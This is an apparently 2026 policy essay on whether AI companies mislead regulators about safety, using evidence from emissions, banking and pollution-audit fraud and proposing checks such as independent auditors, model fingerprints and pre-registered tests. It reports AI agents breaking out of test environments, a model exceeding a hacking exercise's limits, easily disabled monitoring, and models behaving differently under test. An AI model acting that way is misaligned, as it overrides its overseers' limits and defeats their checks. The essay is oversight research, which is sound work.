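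Meta's choice resembles the heater company's decision to submit its five cleanest heaters, except that Meta was trying to impress customers and developers rather than a regulator. Suppose a company tests 20 equally good variants, and luck typically moves each score up or down by about 10 points. On average, the highest-scoring one will score about 19 points above its true level. A company could introduce the same error into an evaluation submission if it tested many versions of a model's safeguards and reported only the best result.

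### Federal and European inquiries

Two larger investigations could produce official findings about both OpenAI and Anthropic. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed on September 30 that it was investigating them and other AI companies over possible risks to consumers, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. It had opened the inquiry that summer.

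In October the FTC demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic (Curi, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, 2026). Each demand was more than 50 pages long and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies (Bot Mutiny, *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports*, 2026, summarizing Curi). These details come from one unnamed source, who also said the agency planned to make senior executives testify. The FTC could use the marketing materials and incident records to compare what the companies told customers with what they knew.

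In October, the European Commission also asked both companies about the break-ins and whether these had affected any organisations in the EU. By December 6 it was still assessing their replies and had not opened formal proceedings. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing to do so in December or January.

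*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks properly, despite the Act's exemption for research.

The companies' replies to the Commission may matter as much as the break-ins. If the Commission made its requests formally under the AI Act, it could fine a company for an incorrect or incomplete answer without proving intent to deceive. Intent remains the hardest part of the case against OpenAI to prove.

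## Do the figures from other industries apply to AI companies?

Figures from other industries can't show how often AI companies mislead regulators. But they make it unreasonable to assume that the rate is close to zero, or that a company must be honest because it has never been caught. The closest comparison is probably with banks that calculate their own risk, but studies of those banks measured how far the estimates were off, not how many banks were dishonest. AI companies can also make false safety claims that they believe, and fraud statistics largely leave out such claims.

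The argument for applying the figures has three parts:

- Firms in many industries mislead regulators or investors at rates that researchers can measure.
- AI companies have similar incentives.
- AI companies therefore probably mislead at a similar rate.

Researchers have measured rates of misreporting for only a few kinds of report, and the results vary widely. About 10% of large US listed companies commit securities fraud in a given year, while US nursing homes leave 43% of serious falls out of their reports. Saying that AI companies misreport at "a similar rate" means little without naming the industry they are being compared with.

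Famous scandals can show that a company knew much more than it admitted, but not how often companies do this. For example, Bommasani and colleagues describe how ExxonMobil's researchers modelled global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy while the company publicly called such projections uncertain or speculative.

AI companies may mislead regulators more or less often than firms in other industries, even if their incentives are similar. All US nursing homes are subject to the same federal reporting rule and compete for the same star ratings, yet the share of falls they fail to report is three times as high in some places as in others.

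### Does competition make cheating more likely?

AI companies compete hard to release better models, and a bad test result can delay a release. The best evidence that competition can corrupt a safety test comes from private garages that test vehicle emissions. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million of these tests at more than 11,000 garages in New York State. Drivers want their cars to pass, so a garage that fails them may lose their repair business. For each extra competitor within 0.2 miles, a garage passed about one more of every 100 cars that would otherwise have failed.

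Two comparisons suggest that cheating explains this. Garages that tested only their own fleets had no customers to lose, and their pass rates did not rise with the number of competitors nearby. The effect also nearly disappeared for cars built in 2001 or later, whose test was harder to manipulate.

Frontier AI companies may face this pressure even though there are only a few of them. Bennett and colleagues found that the first nearby competitor had the largest effect. New garages also responded to competition at least three times as strongly as established ones, so newer AI companies that are trying to catch up may be more susceptible too.

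Tighter rules can add to the pressure to cheat if nobody checks compliance properly. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen’s Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* (2017) describes a study by Kejia Hu and Sunil Chopra, who used roadside measurements of 288,350 vehicles in Europe. They estimated that each 1% tightening of the emissions standard raised the probability of misconduct by 1.72%, almost twice the effect of competition. Stricter standards cost more to meet, so a carmaker saves more by cheating.

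However, other research finds that competition makes firms behave better. *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?*, a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, reports that companies facing more competition committed less misconduct. Misconduct also fell in industries where large tariff cuts suddenly brought in foreign competitors. Companies that misbehaved went on to do worse in the market, but only if they had strong competitors.

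These findings are compatible if the effect of competition depends on whether customers punish the misconduct. Drivers wanted lenient tests, and car buyers couldn't measure their cars' exhaust. But customers who feel cheated can leave if there is another supplier. An AI company's customers would probably leave if its agents leaked their data. They have much less reason to leave over a weak test for biological weapons risk, which they can't judge and which makes the product no worse for them. Competition therefore seems more likely to increase misleading reporting on catastrophic risk than to reduce it.

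AI companies already interpret their safety rules in their own favor. According to *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, a newsletter article, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9% on MASK, a test of whether models lie. This was over the limit in xAI's own policy, but the company said the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. The case suggests that a safety limit is less likely to stop a release when the company can decide whether it applies. It isn't evidence that xAI deceived a regulator, since the company gave its reason openly.

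### Other reasons to expect more misleading reports

AI companies have no standards for measuring danger comparable to the detailed accounting standards for measuring revenue. Bommasani and colleagues called evaluation methods "nascent and ad hoc" in 2025 and said there was no common standard for measuring how much AI adds to what people can do. Without such a standard, a company can choose an easy test and report the result accurately.

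*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a forum post about OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, argued that the companies published test results that often looked strong, then said the models were safe without explaining why such results indicated safety. It also argued that the companies did too little to bring out their models' full abilities, and that outsiders couldn't tell how much this mattered. These are a critic's judgements, and a poor explanation is not necessarily misleading, but it makes it hard for a regulator to notice if something is wrong.

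Regulators also know less than the companies do. German bank supervisors had approved every model and still missed the banks' low estimates. California's emergency services agency has far less power to check what it receives than they did.

Another reason for concern is that harming outsiders does little damage to a firm's reputation. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2015), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, studied penalties that UK regulators announced between 2001 and January 2011. The regulators normally disclosed the misconduct and the fine together, only after the investigation was over, so share prices reacted to a single announcement. In the US, the news usually comes out over several years. Firms that had wronged their customers or investors suffered a reputational loss nearly nine times the fine, but share prices did not react when firms had harmed only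 third parties.

### Reasons to expect fewer

The public and the press watch frontier AI companies more closely than they watch a typical nursing home or medium-sized bank. Dyck and colleagues found that the prospect of a better reputation gave most potential whistleblowers little reason to expose fraud, but did motivate journalists in large cases. A false safety report from a leading AI company would be a large case. But scrutiny works best on conduct that leaves traces outside the company, and a badly run internal test may leave none.

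Staff at AI companies may also be more willing to speak out than staff in most industries, since many chose the work partly because they worry about AI risk. In 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for the right to warn the public. They also complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns, which is evidence that the companies had ways to discourage employees who wanted to speak.

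The best reason to expect fewer misleading reports from AI companies is that they voluntarily publish unflattering information. Anthropic searched its own records for break-ins, and OpenAI rated one of its models "critical" for cybersecurity risk. Lemieux and Abouzeid also quote OpenAI as saying it doesn't believe the industry has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", whereas tobacco companies made no comparable statement about cigarettes.

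AI Frontiers' *Smokescreen* accepts that this difference limits the tobacco analogy, but offers a cynical explanation for it. AI leaders may emphasise the dangers to present themselves as the only people who can manage them, and regulators may then rely on their companies for guidance. A warning that a model is dangerously capable also advertises its capability. This explanation is less convincing for the incident reports, because it is hard to see how a company gains from admitting that it missed a break-in by its own agents.

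Voluntary disclosure still can't establish a low rate, because a company might publish nineteen embarrassing cases and leave out a twentieth that is worse.

The reasons to expect more misleading reports from AI companies than from firms in other industries seem somewhat stronger for internal tests, which outsiders can't see. For incidents that affect other organisations, scrutiny and outside records may well make AI companies' reports more accurate than average.

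### Which industry is the best comparison?

Listed companies' accounts provide the only good estimate of the share of firms that mislead in a given year. But they don't closely resemble AI safety disclosures, because they mostly describe past events and an outside auditor checks them.

Product certification looks more like AI evaluation, because manufacturers submit test results to get their products onto the market. The figures in this area can be extremely high. *“Suspicious” emission levels were found in at least 77% of tests* (2023), from the nonprofit research group ICCT, reports that at least 40% of official tests on European diesel cars showed "extreme" emissions. ICCT considers these almost certain evidence of a method that may now count as a prohibited defeat device. The problem affected manufacturers generally, not just Volkswagen.

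But the 77% figure is a share of tests, not the share of carmakers that lied. The EU's highest court did not clarify what the law prohibited until 2020 and 2022, after manufacturers had sold most of the cars, so some may have believed their designs were legal. AI companies could face the same problem if a court later settles the meaning of a vague term such as "loss of control".

It also matters whether a figure counts cars or garages. Bennett and colleagues cite earlier studies estimating that 20% to 50% of cars that should fail an emissions test pass because of fraud. They also cite an undercover audit in Salt Lake City that caught nearly 10% of garages openly testing one car in place of another.

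Banks' risk models are the closest match, because a bank, like an AI company, gains from a low estimate of a rare event. Behn and colleagues note that many banks have more than 100 such models with thousands of parameters, which makes it hard for supervisors to notice a choice that favors the bank. They also found that German banks short of capital, like American ones, reported lower risk for the same borrower than other banks did. An AI company waiting to release a model is in a similar position when it decides how thoroughly to test for a rare catastrophe.

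The bank comparison is therefore mainly useful for showing how an AI company's reports might become misleading, through many defensible choices that all skew the reports in the same direction. It does not provide a percentage of dishonest companies. The only such figure is the 10% from listed companies, so the following calculation uses it, although nobody has shown that it applies to AI companies.

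### An illustration with five companies

Suppose each of five AI companies independently has a 10% chance of misleading its regulator in a given year. The chance that at least one does so is 41% (1 − 0.9^5). If one third of misleading companies are exposed, each company has about a 3.3% chance of misleading its regulator and being exposed. The chance that this happens to at least one of the five is about 16% (1 − 0.9667^5).

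A year without a scandal is therefore the most likely outcome, but it is weak evidence that the companies are honest. If nobody is exposed, the chance that at least one of the five companies is misleading regulators falls only from 41% to 30%.

A clean record is also weak evidence that a single company is honest. If 10% of companies mislead regulators and a third of those are exposed, then of 300 companies, 30 would be misleading, and 20 of those would not be exposed. Those 20 would be among the 290 companies with clean records, so a clean record lowers the estimated chance that a company is misleading regulators only from 10% to about 7%.

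| Assumed prevalence | At least one of five is misleading | At least one is exposed | A company with no exposed case is misleading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 10% | 3% | 1.3% |
| 10% | 41% | 16% | 7% |
| 30% | 83% | 41% | 22% |

The results depend heavily on the assumed prevalence and on the detection rate. Nobody knows the true prevalence. The one-third detection rate covers a period of about two years, which is equivalent to roughly 18% for one year. With an 18% detection rate and 10% prevalence, the chance of at least one exposure in a year drops from 16% to 9%.

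### Why the companies are probably not independent

AI companies use similar tests, hire from the same small group of researchers and watch each other's release dates. If a common test misses a danger, several system cards could be wrong at once. In the extreme case where all five companies mislead in the same years, the chance that at least one is misleading in a given year is 10%, compared with 41% if they mislead independently. But in those years the regulator can't trust any of them. In both cases, an average of 0.5 companies mislead per year.

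Firms can also coordinate on purpose. *Colluding against Environmental Regulation* (Alé-Chilet, Chen and colleagues, 2024) analyses an agreement between BMW, Daimler and Volkswagen to limit the size of exhaust-cleaning fluid tanks, which take up luggage space. The tanks in the paper's data held 16 litres on average, 13 litres less than the cars needed to meet the emissions standard.

Alé-Chilet and colleagues estimate that acting together reduced the three companies' expected penalties by at least €69 million to €345 million, depending on what they would have done separately. When several firms break a rule, they share the blame and no honest competitor has a reason to report them. A small tank also looks less suspicious if competitors' cars have one.

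None of the AI cases described so far involves such an agreement. But even without one, if every company's testing is weak, a regulator that compares the companies only with each other would see nothing unusual.

Firms also aren't exposed independently of one another. After the break-in at Hugging Face, authorities in the US and Europe questioned Anthropic as well as OpenAI. One scandal can therefore reveal others, as happened when Arthur Andersen collapsed. A long period with few known cases may then end with many in a single year.

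### Safety claims that are sincere but false

Unlike a company that invents revenue, an AI company may not know whether its own safety claim is true. Hochberg (2026) warns in *Fixed or just hidden?* that a company may report a fault as fixed when its monitoring has only stopped detecting it.

A report that is wrong without anyone at the company knowing could mislead a regulator as badly as a lie, and it would be harder to expose. No employee could alert the regulator, and the company's emails would show only that the people who wrote the report believed it.

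Securities fraud is therefore the wrong comparison for these claims. A better one may be the estimate that 41% of large listed companies have errors in their accounts that are more serious than clerical slips, since it includes honest mistakes. Many of those errors are trivial, but companies have had far longer to learn to keep accounts than to learn to tell whether an AI model is safe.

A company can reduce the problem by reporting its evidence along with its conclusion. For example, it could follow "We fixed the fault" with "Our monitor flagged the fault in 40 of 10,000 runs before the change and in none of 10,000 since." The second statement is true even if the fault remains, and it lets the regulator ask what the monitor could have missed. If the company knows that its monitor is unreliable and still writes only "We fixed the fault", the claim is no longer an honest error.

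## Who should check AI companies' safety reports?

The best evidence supports using a checker that the company doesn't choose or pay. In an experiment with Indian factories, a system built on this principle cut false pollution readings by about 80%. Nobody has tried the full system on AI companies. The most thorough published reviews of a single AI developer come from METR, a nonprofit that works inside Anthropic at the company's invitation and has to accept some redactions.

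### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, heavily polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to send the state regulator a yearly report from an outside auditor. Most factories choose and pay a private audit firm. The rules include sensible safeguards: audit teams need a new certificate every two years, a firm can't audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and an auditor that files inaccurate reports can lose its certificate.

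These safeguards did little. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. A proper audit cost about 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were presumably reporting readings they had never taken.

The experiment covered 473 factories. About half, chosen at random, entered a new system that differed from the old one in four ways:

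- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically within two weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

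The researchers also sent the colleges to some factories under the old system, without telling the auditors. At those factories, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading below the legal limit. Many of the false readings were only just below it, where they would attract less attention than a very clean result. Under the new system, the rate was about 6%, or 23 percentage points lower. Pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest factories.

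In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems and still found the improvement, so the new system didn't work simply by bringing in more honest auditors.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every factory in the new system got all of them. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Repeat readings would do little if a reputation for leniency still won an auditor more business, and a factory could undo the effect of higher pay with a bribe.

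### What carries over to AI

The audits that Illinois will require from 2028 resemble Gujarat's old system, since each AI company will hire and pay its own auditor. Even with no payment tied to the result, an auditor will know that a disappointed client can hire someone else next year. With so few companies, the state could easily charge each one a fee and pay the auditor itself.

Randomly assigning auditors would work less well for AI companies than it did in Gujarat, which had dozens of audit firms and hundreds of factories. Only a few organisations can test a frontier model in depth. If there were three qualified auditors, each would expect to audit the same company again soon. But the company still couldn't dismiss an auditor over an unfavourable report, which is probably the main benefit of random assignment.

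Repeat checks seem the easiest part to copy, because they use little of the experts' time. If an auditor misreports 5 of 50 test results, and a second team has a 20% chance of rerunning each test, the team has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8^5) of rerunning at least one of the five misreported tests.

Accuracy bonuses would be the hardest to copy because they need a correct answer to compare with. For a chimney, a second laboratory can repeat the measurement. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and that companies don't make standardised claims that anyone could cleanly verify. A bonus might then reward auditors for agreeing with each other. It would work better for narrow facts, such as how many test runs a company did or whether its list of incidents is complete.

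Gujarat's factories also had a reason to care what the auditor wrote, because the regulator often punished violations and could have a factory's electricity cut off. California's emergency services office has no comparable power, so a more accurate report to it might change a company's behaviour much less.

### What private reviewers could check

Two proposals describe what private reviewers of AI companies might do. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) covers the narrower job of checking whether a company follows its own published framework, and outlines minimal, more ambitious and comprehensive versions. Such a review would suit a dispute like the one over OpenAI's missing risk tiers, where the main question is whether the company kept its promises.

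*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes broader audits with access to non-public information. It defines four levels of assurance, from time-limited audits to continuous verification that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. The levels are useful because "independently audited" could otherwise mean anything from a week of reading documents to a permanent team with access to the company's systems.

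Existing reviews are far below the top level. METR said that when it reviewed Anthropic in 2025, it had to take many answers on trust, and that its methods would not be robust against a developer trying to game the process.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic regularly publishes a report on the risk of catastrophe from its models. Its August 2026 *Risk Report* argued that the risk from misalignment was low as of July. The argument rests on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that expected harm from known misalignment is low.

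Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) present METR's assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, without the wider access METR staff later received, and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could redact any part of the review or veto its publication, but did neither, and its comments led only to minor changes.

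Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their reason is much less comforting than Anthropic's own, because the models' abilities are growing quickly.

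The internal version contained examples, left out of the public one, that led Jurkovic and colleagues to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. In the public version, Anthropic did admit that its monitoring didn't cover all use of AI agents and could be disabled in simple ways, but it withheld the details to keep them out of search engines and training data. That is a good reason for secrecy, since a model could learn from such details how to avoid being watched. But the omission left outside readers with too favourable a picture. A reviewer can correct this without revealing the details by stating whether the hidden evidence makes the company's safeguards look stronger or weaker, as METR did.

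A company's veto over reviews is a problem even if the company never uses it, because readers can't tell whether the published reviews were chosen for being favorable, much as the five gas heaters were chosen for being the cleanest.

### What closer access revealed

METR had already found an error in Anthropic's previous report, from February, which argued that the risk of a catastrophe from models automating research was very low. Anthropic's summary of a staff survey had counted a missing answer as a "no" (METR, 2026). METR said it would probably have rejected the report's conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but it agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

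Evaluators then got much closer access. On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's and would publish its risk assessments. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members use company equipment and office space, and Anthropic can still require redactions of some sensitive findings.

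In a larger project inside Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, METR studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on training and staffing, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

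The public can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the material could help other AI developers move faster. METR negotiated the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether they mattered to its findings, so readers at least know how much they are taking on trust.

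METR's access also showed that Anthropic's public statement differed from its internal view. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but thought the July models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

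The public statement was optimistic but not false. It matched Anthropic's best guess but left out how close the estimate was and how unsure the company felt. Only someone who had seen both versions could have noticed the omission.

An outside check can also help before the checker has read anything. Anthropic discovered the fourth of its hacking incidents because it was gathering transcripts for METR. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed a set in which the models had internet access. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

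### Government testers

A government institute doesn't need a company's repeat business, and can publish results the company would rather not see. In August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had gone beyond the limits of a hacking exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that this happened in 9 of 43 runs. In October Anthropic published its own analysis of these runs alongside an independent one, so readers can compare the two.

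The episode also shows that moving tests from a company to a government doesn't make them safe. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, as it normally did, and the model's actions affected real people and organisations. The institute has since stopped leaving access on.

Testing a model also reveals little about the company. The UK institute could measure how Mythos 5 behaved in 43 runs, but it could not learn from them whether Anthropic had missed an incident in its own records. The institute also relies on companies to cooperate voluntarily. The European Commission is in a stronger position because it can demand documents as well as test models.

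### Employees

Employees can see internal records without anyone's permission, and they expose many corporate frauds. SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents, so it might not cover an engineer who maintains test environments and notices that agents have reached the internet. An earlier draft also covered contractors and unpaid advisers.

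This narrowing matters less because California's general whistleblower law already protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law to the government. But only the smaller group covered by SB 53 is protected when reporting dangers that don't clearly break a law. Many alarming events could be of this kind, because SB 53 defines reportable incidents narrowly.

The EU's whistleblower directive covers more people, protecting contractors and former staff as well as employees, and has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. The Commission's AI Office has also run an anonymous online channel for whistleblowers since November 2025. An engineer in San Francisco could use it, but European law would probably do little to stop an American employer from firing them.

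Employees can't replace an auditor, because nobody can schedule a whistleblower. They are also more useful against deliberate concealment than against sincere mistakes.

### Plans in Washington

The White House has preferred to let the industry police itself. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) quotes an official who said of the leading companies, "These people are not 12-year-olds." Later in September, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose voluntary commitments include working with independent auditors or evaluators.

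Reuters reported on December 3, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, and to form internal safety teams. As in Gujarat's old system, the companies hire their own auditors. Minimum standards for internal controls are not due until a month after the hiring deadline, so companies may choose their auditors before anyone knows exactly what the auditors will check.

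Three proposals in Congress would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None had become law by December 4.

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, so it could be hard to say what a company had failed to meet.
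- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. A company that wants approval has a strong reason to answer questions, but this check would come too late for incidents during training and testing.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It is the best match for the problems that METR found, because an evaluator on the inside can compare public statements with internal ones. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

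### How the options compare

| Option | Who chooses the checker | Who pays | Access | Who sees the findings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gujarat, old system | Factory | Factory | Three visits a year | Factory and regulator |
| Gujarat, new system | Random draw | Central fund | The same, plus repeat readings | Factory and regulator |
| Illinois audit, from 2028 | Company | Company | Unredacted documents | State; public gets a summary and a redacted copy |
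| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Donors | Similar to an employee's | Public, with redactions |
| UK AI Security Institute | Government, if the company cooperates | Taxpayers | The model | Public, in published reports |
| European Commission | Commission | Commission | Documents and the model, by legal power | Commission |
| White House accord | Company | Company | Not settled | Not settled |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government | Not settled | Inside the company | Not settled |
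| Employees | Nobody | Nobody | Whatever their job shows them | Authorities, or the company's own channel |

None of the options for checking AI companies' reports combines everything that worked in Gujarat. METR has the best access, but only when companies invite it. The Commission has legal power and doesn't need the company's business, but the public may not see what it finds.

### Cost, security and capture

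Cost is the weakest objection for the largest companies. METR's project at Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, or roughly half a year of one person's work. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) estimated that it could usefully spend around $5 million on each of its main areas of work in 2026. That is less than 1% of revenue for any company above SB 53's $500 million threshold. Qualified people are harder to find than money, which is another reason to use them for random repeat checks instead of having two teams redo everything.

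The security objection is more serious, since every outsider with access is another way for secrets to leak. METR (2026) reports two security incidents of its own in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models in March, and in May tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an access point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information but considers both near misses.

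METR protects confidential information by restricting who knows what. Its *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it under a codename. Using the company's own computers, as the team at Anthropic does, probably reduces the risk of leaks further. Companies could also give a government body the evidence they can't publish, which would keep it from competitors without hiding it from everyone.

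The hardest problem is capture, where a checker becomes too close to the company to criticise it. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it isn't, because METR is too small and too close to Anthropic socially, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works in a building that also hosts some of them. Gyges thinks many METR staff would fail the independence rules for accountants.

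Curi adds that a lead outside investigator of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replied that Christiano joined after the investigation ended, and that METR takes no funding from frontier AI companies. People in the field also say that it has always been small, and that former employees of AI companies are well qualified to judge the models. Both replies are fair, but Anthropic can still end the evaluators' access. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors.

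METR's published criticism of Anthropic is some evidence that it has stayed independent of the company. But in all three of its reviews of Anthropic's February and August reports, METR criticized the evidence or the company's judgement and still agreed that the risk was low. An honest reviewer would do this if Anthropic was right, but so would one reluctant to contradict the company that gave it access. A second team with the same internal evidence, not chosen by Anthropic, could help show which explains METR's agreement.

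## How can a model evaluation submission be made checkable?

An authority can check many of the facts in an evaluation submission, such as which model the company tested and what score the model got. It has to rely partly on judgement to decide whether the company chose the right test, or tried hard enough to bring out the model's full ability. Omissions are the hardest to rule out, because an inspector can only examine records that exist.

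### Lessons from pollution monitors

In the US, many monitoring sites measured particulate pollution only one day in six to save money, and the EPA published the dates a year ahead. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to compare monitored and unmonitored days. Particulate pollution around these sites was 1.6% lower on monitored days. The gap exceeded 7% when a county was close to the legal limit, and was almost zero when its air had recently been good. Sites that measured every day had no gap.

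Even if every one of these readings were accurate, the average would still be too low. Local governments seem to have helped lower the readings, since they were 10% more likely on monitored days to issue warnings asking people to pollute less. Random monitoring dates would have cost the EPA more to administer, but an AI regulator would have only a handful of companies to check without notice.

In China, city officials used to collect air pollution readings for the central government, and could leave out very polluted hours or report a lower number. Then the government automated the stations, which began sending readings directly and in real time. Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, studied 654 stations in 123 cities. Reported levels of PM10, a common measure of particulates, jumped by 35 micrograms per cubic metre, or 35% of the average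 after automation. Satellites detected no change in the air, and the researchers note that the instruments measuring PM10 were the same as before.

Automating the monitors didn't end the cheating. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) describes officials spraying water near sensors and stuffing cotton into them. In 2016 the central government handed the stations to six private firms that it chose and paid. Cities then began giving other work to the firm that ran their monitors. After these contracts, the stations' readings showed cleaner air, but satellite data showed no such improvement. By a rough calculation, this undid at least 65% of the reform's benefit in the cities involved. An AI regulator that pays its own evaluators should therefore also stop them from taking other work from the companies they check.

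### Is the tested model the released one?

A company could test a cautious version of a model and release a different one. A cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, can reveal the switch. It is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file of any size. The same file always produces the same fingerprint, but changing a single number in the model's weights produces a completely different one, and it is practically impossible to make a second file with the same fingerprint. The company gives the authority the fingerprint of the tested model. An inspector later calculates the fingerprint of the model on the company's servers and compares the two.

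A company serves a model's weights together with hidden instructions, filters, tools and settings, and can change any of these additions without changing the model's name. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, examined the configuration codes that OpenAI's service returns with its answers. In 69,600 observations over two months, none of six model names consistently referred to one configuration, even those that were supposed to be fixed versions. Many of the changes may have been harmless maintenance, but a safety test of a named model doesn't necessarily apply to what users get under that name a month later.

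The submission should include a fingerprint of each part, and the company should report any changes to those parts. Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings lapse automatically when their key assumptions no longer hold. Repeating every test after each small change would be impractical, so the authority could specify in advance which changes require which tests.

Fingerprints would not have caught Volkswagen, because its cars ran the same software in the laboratory and on the road. A model that behaves differently under test also has the same fingerprint in both settings. Catching it requires making tests look like ordinary use, or comparing its test behaviour with records of real use.

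### Did the company try hard enough?

Suppose a model succeeds at a hacking task in 10% of attempts. A company that allows one attempt will probably report a failure, while one that allows ten has a 65% chance of seeing at least one success (1 − 0.9^10). The submission should therefore state how many attempts the model had, which tools it could use, how much computing power and staff time the company spent, and whether it gave the model extra training for the task.

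An independent team should then rerun some of the tests with more effort. If it only repeats the company's method, it will confirm the score and miss any weakness in the method. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to set their own measures and criteria. Even a strong rerun gives only a minimum estimate of what the model can do, since someone may later find a better way to use it.

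The rerun should include questions the company has never seen. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) cites strong evidence that test questions had leaked into the training of roughly half of 31 models. A company has little reason to want a leak in a test of dangerous knowledge, because the leak makes its model look more dangerous. It has more to gain from a leak in a test of whether the model refuses dangerous requests, because it could train the model to refuse the exact requests in the test. The model might still answer similar requests.

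### Did the company pick its best results?

Registering tests in advance makes it harder for a company to pick favorable results afterwards. Before testing, the company files a plan listing which tests it will run, how often, and what score it would consider dangerous. It can keep the plan secret by filing only a cryptographic fingerprint of it. When the company later reveals the plan, the regulator checks that the fingerprint matches. *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026) proposes a similar system for published test scores, using a blockchain. A regulator could keep the fingerprints itself, without a blockchain.

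A company could get around this by registering twenty plans and revealing only the one that gave the best result. The authority should count the plans and make the company reveal all of them. The company could also test the model privately first and register only the tests it expects to pass. Preventing that would require the company to log every run, including abandoned runs and runs on unreleased versions, such as Meta's unused Llama 4 variants.

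A company can include in each log entry a fingerprint of the previous entry, and send the latest fingerprint to the authority every day. If someone later deletes or edits an old entry, the fingerprints will no longer match. However, this method can't detect runs the company never logged.

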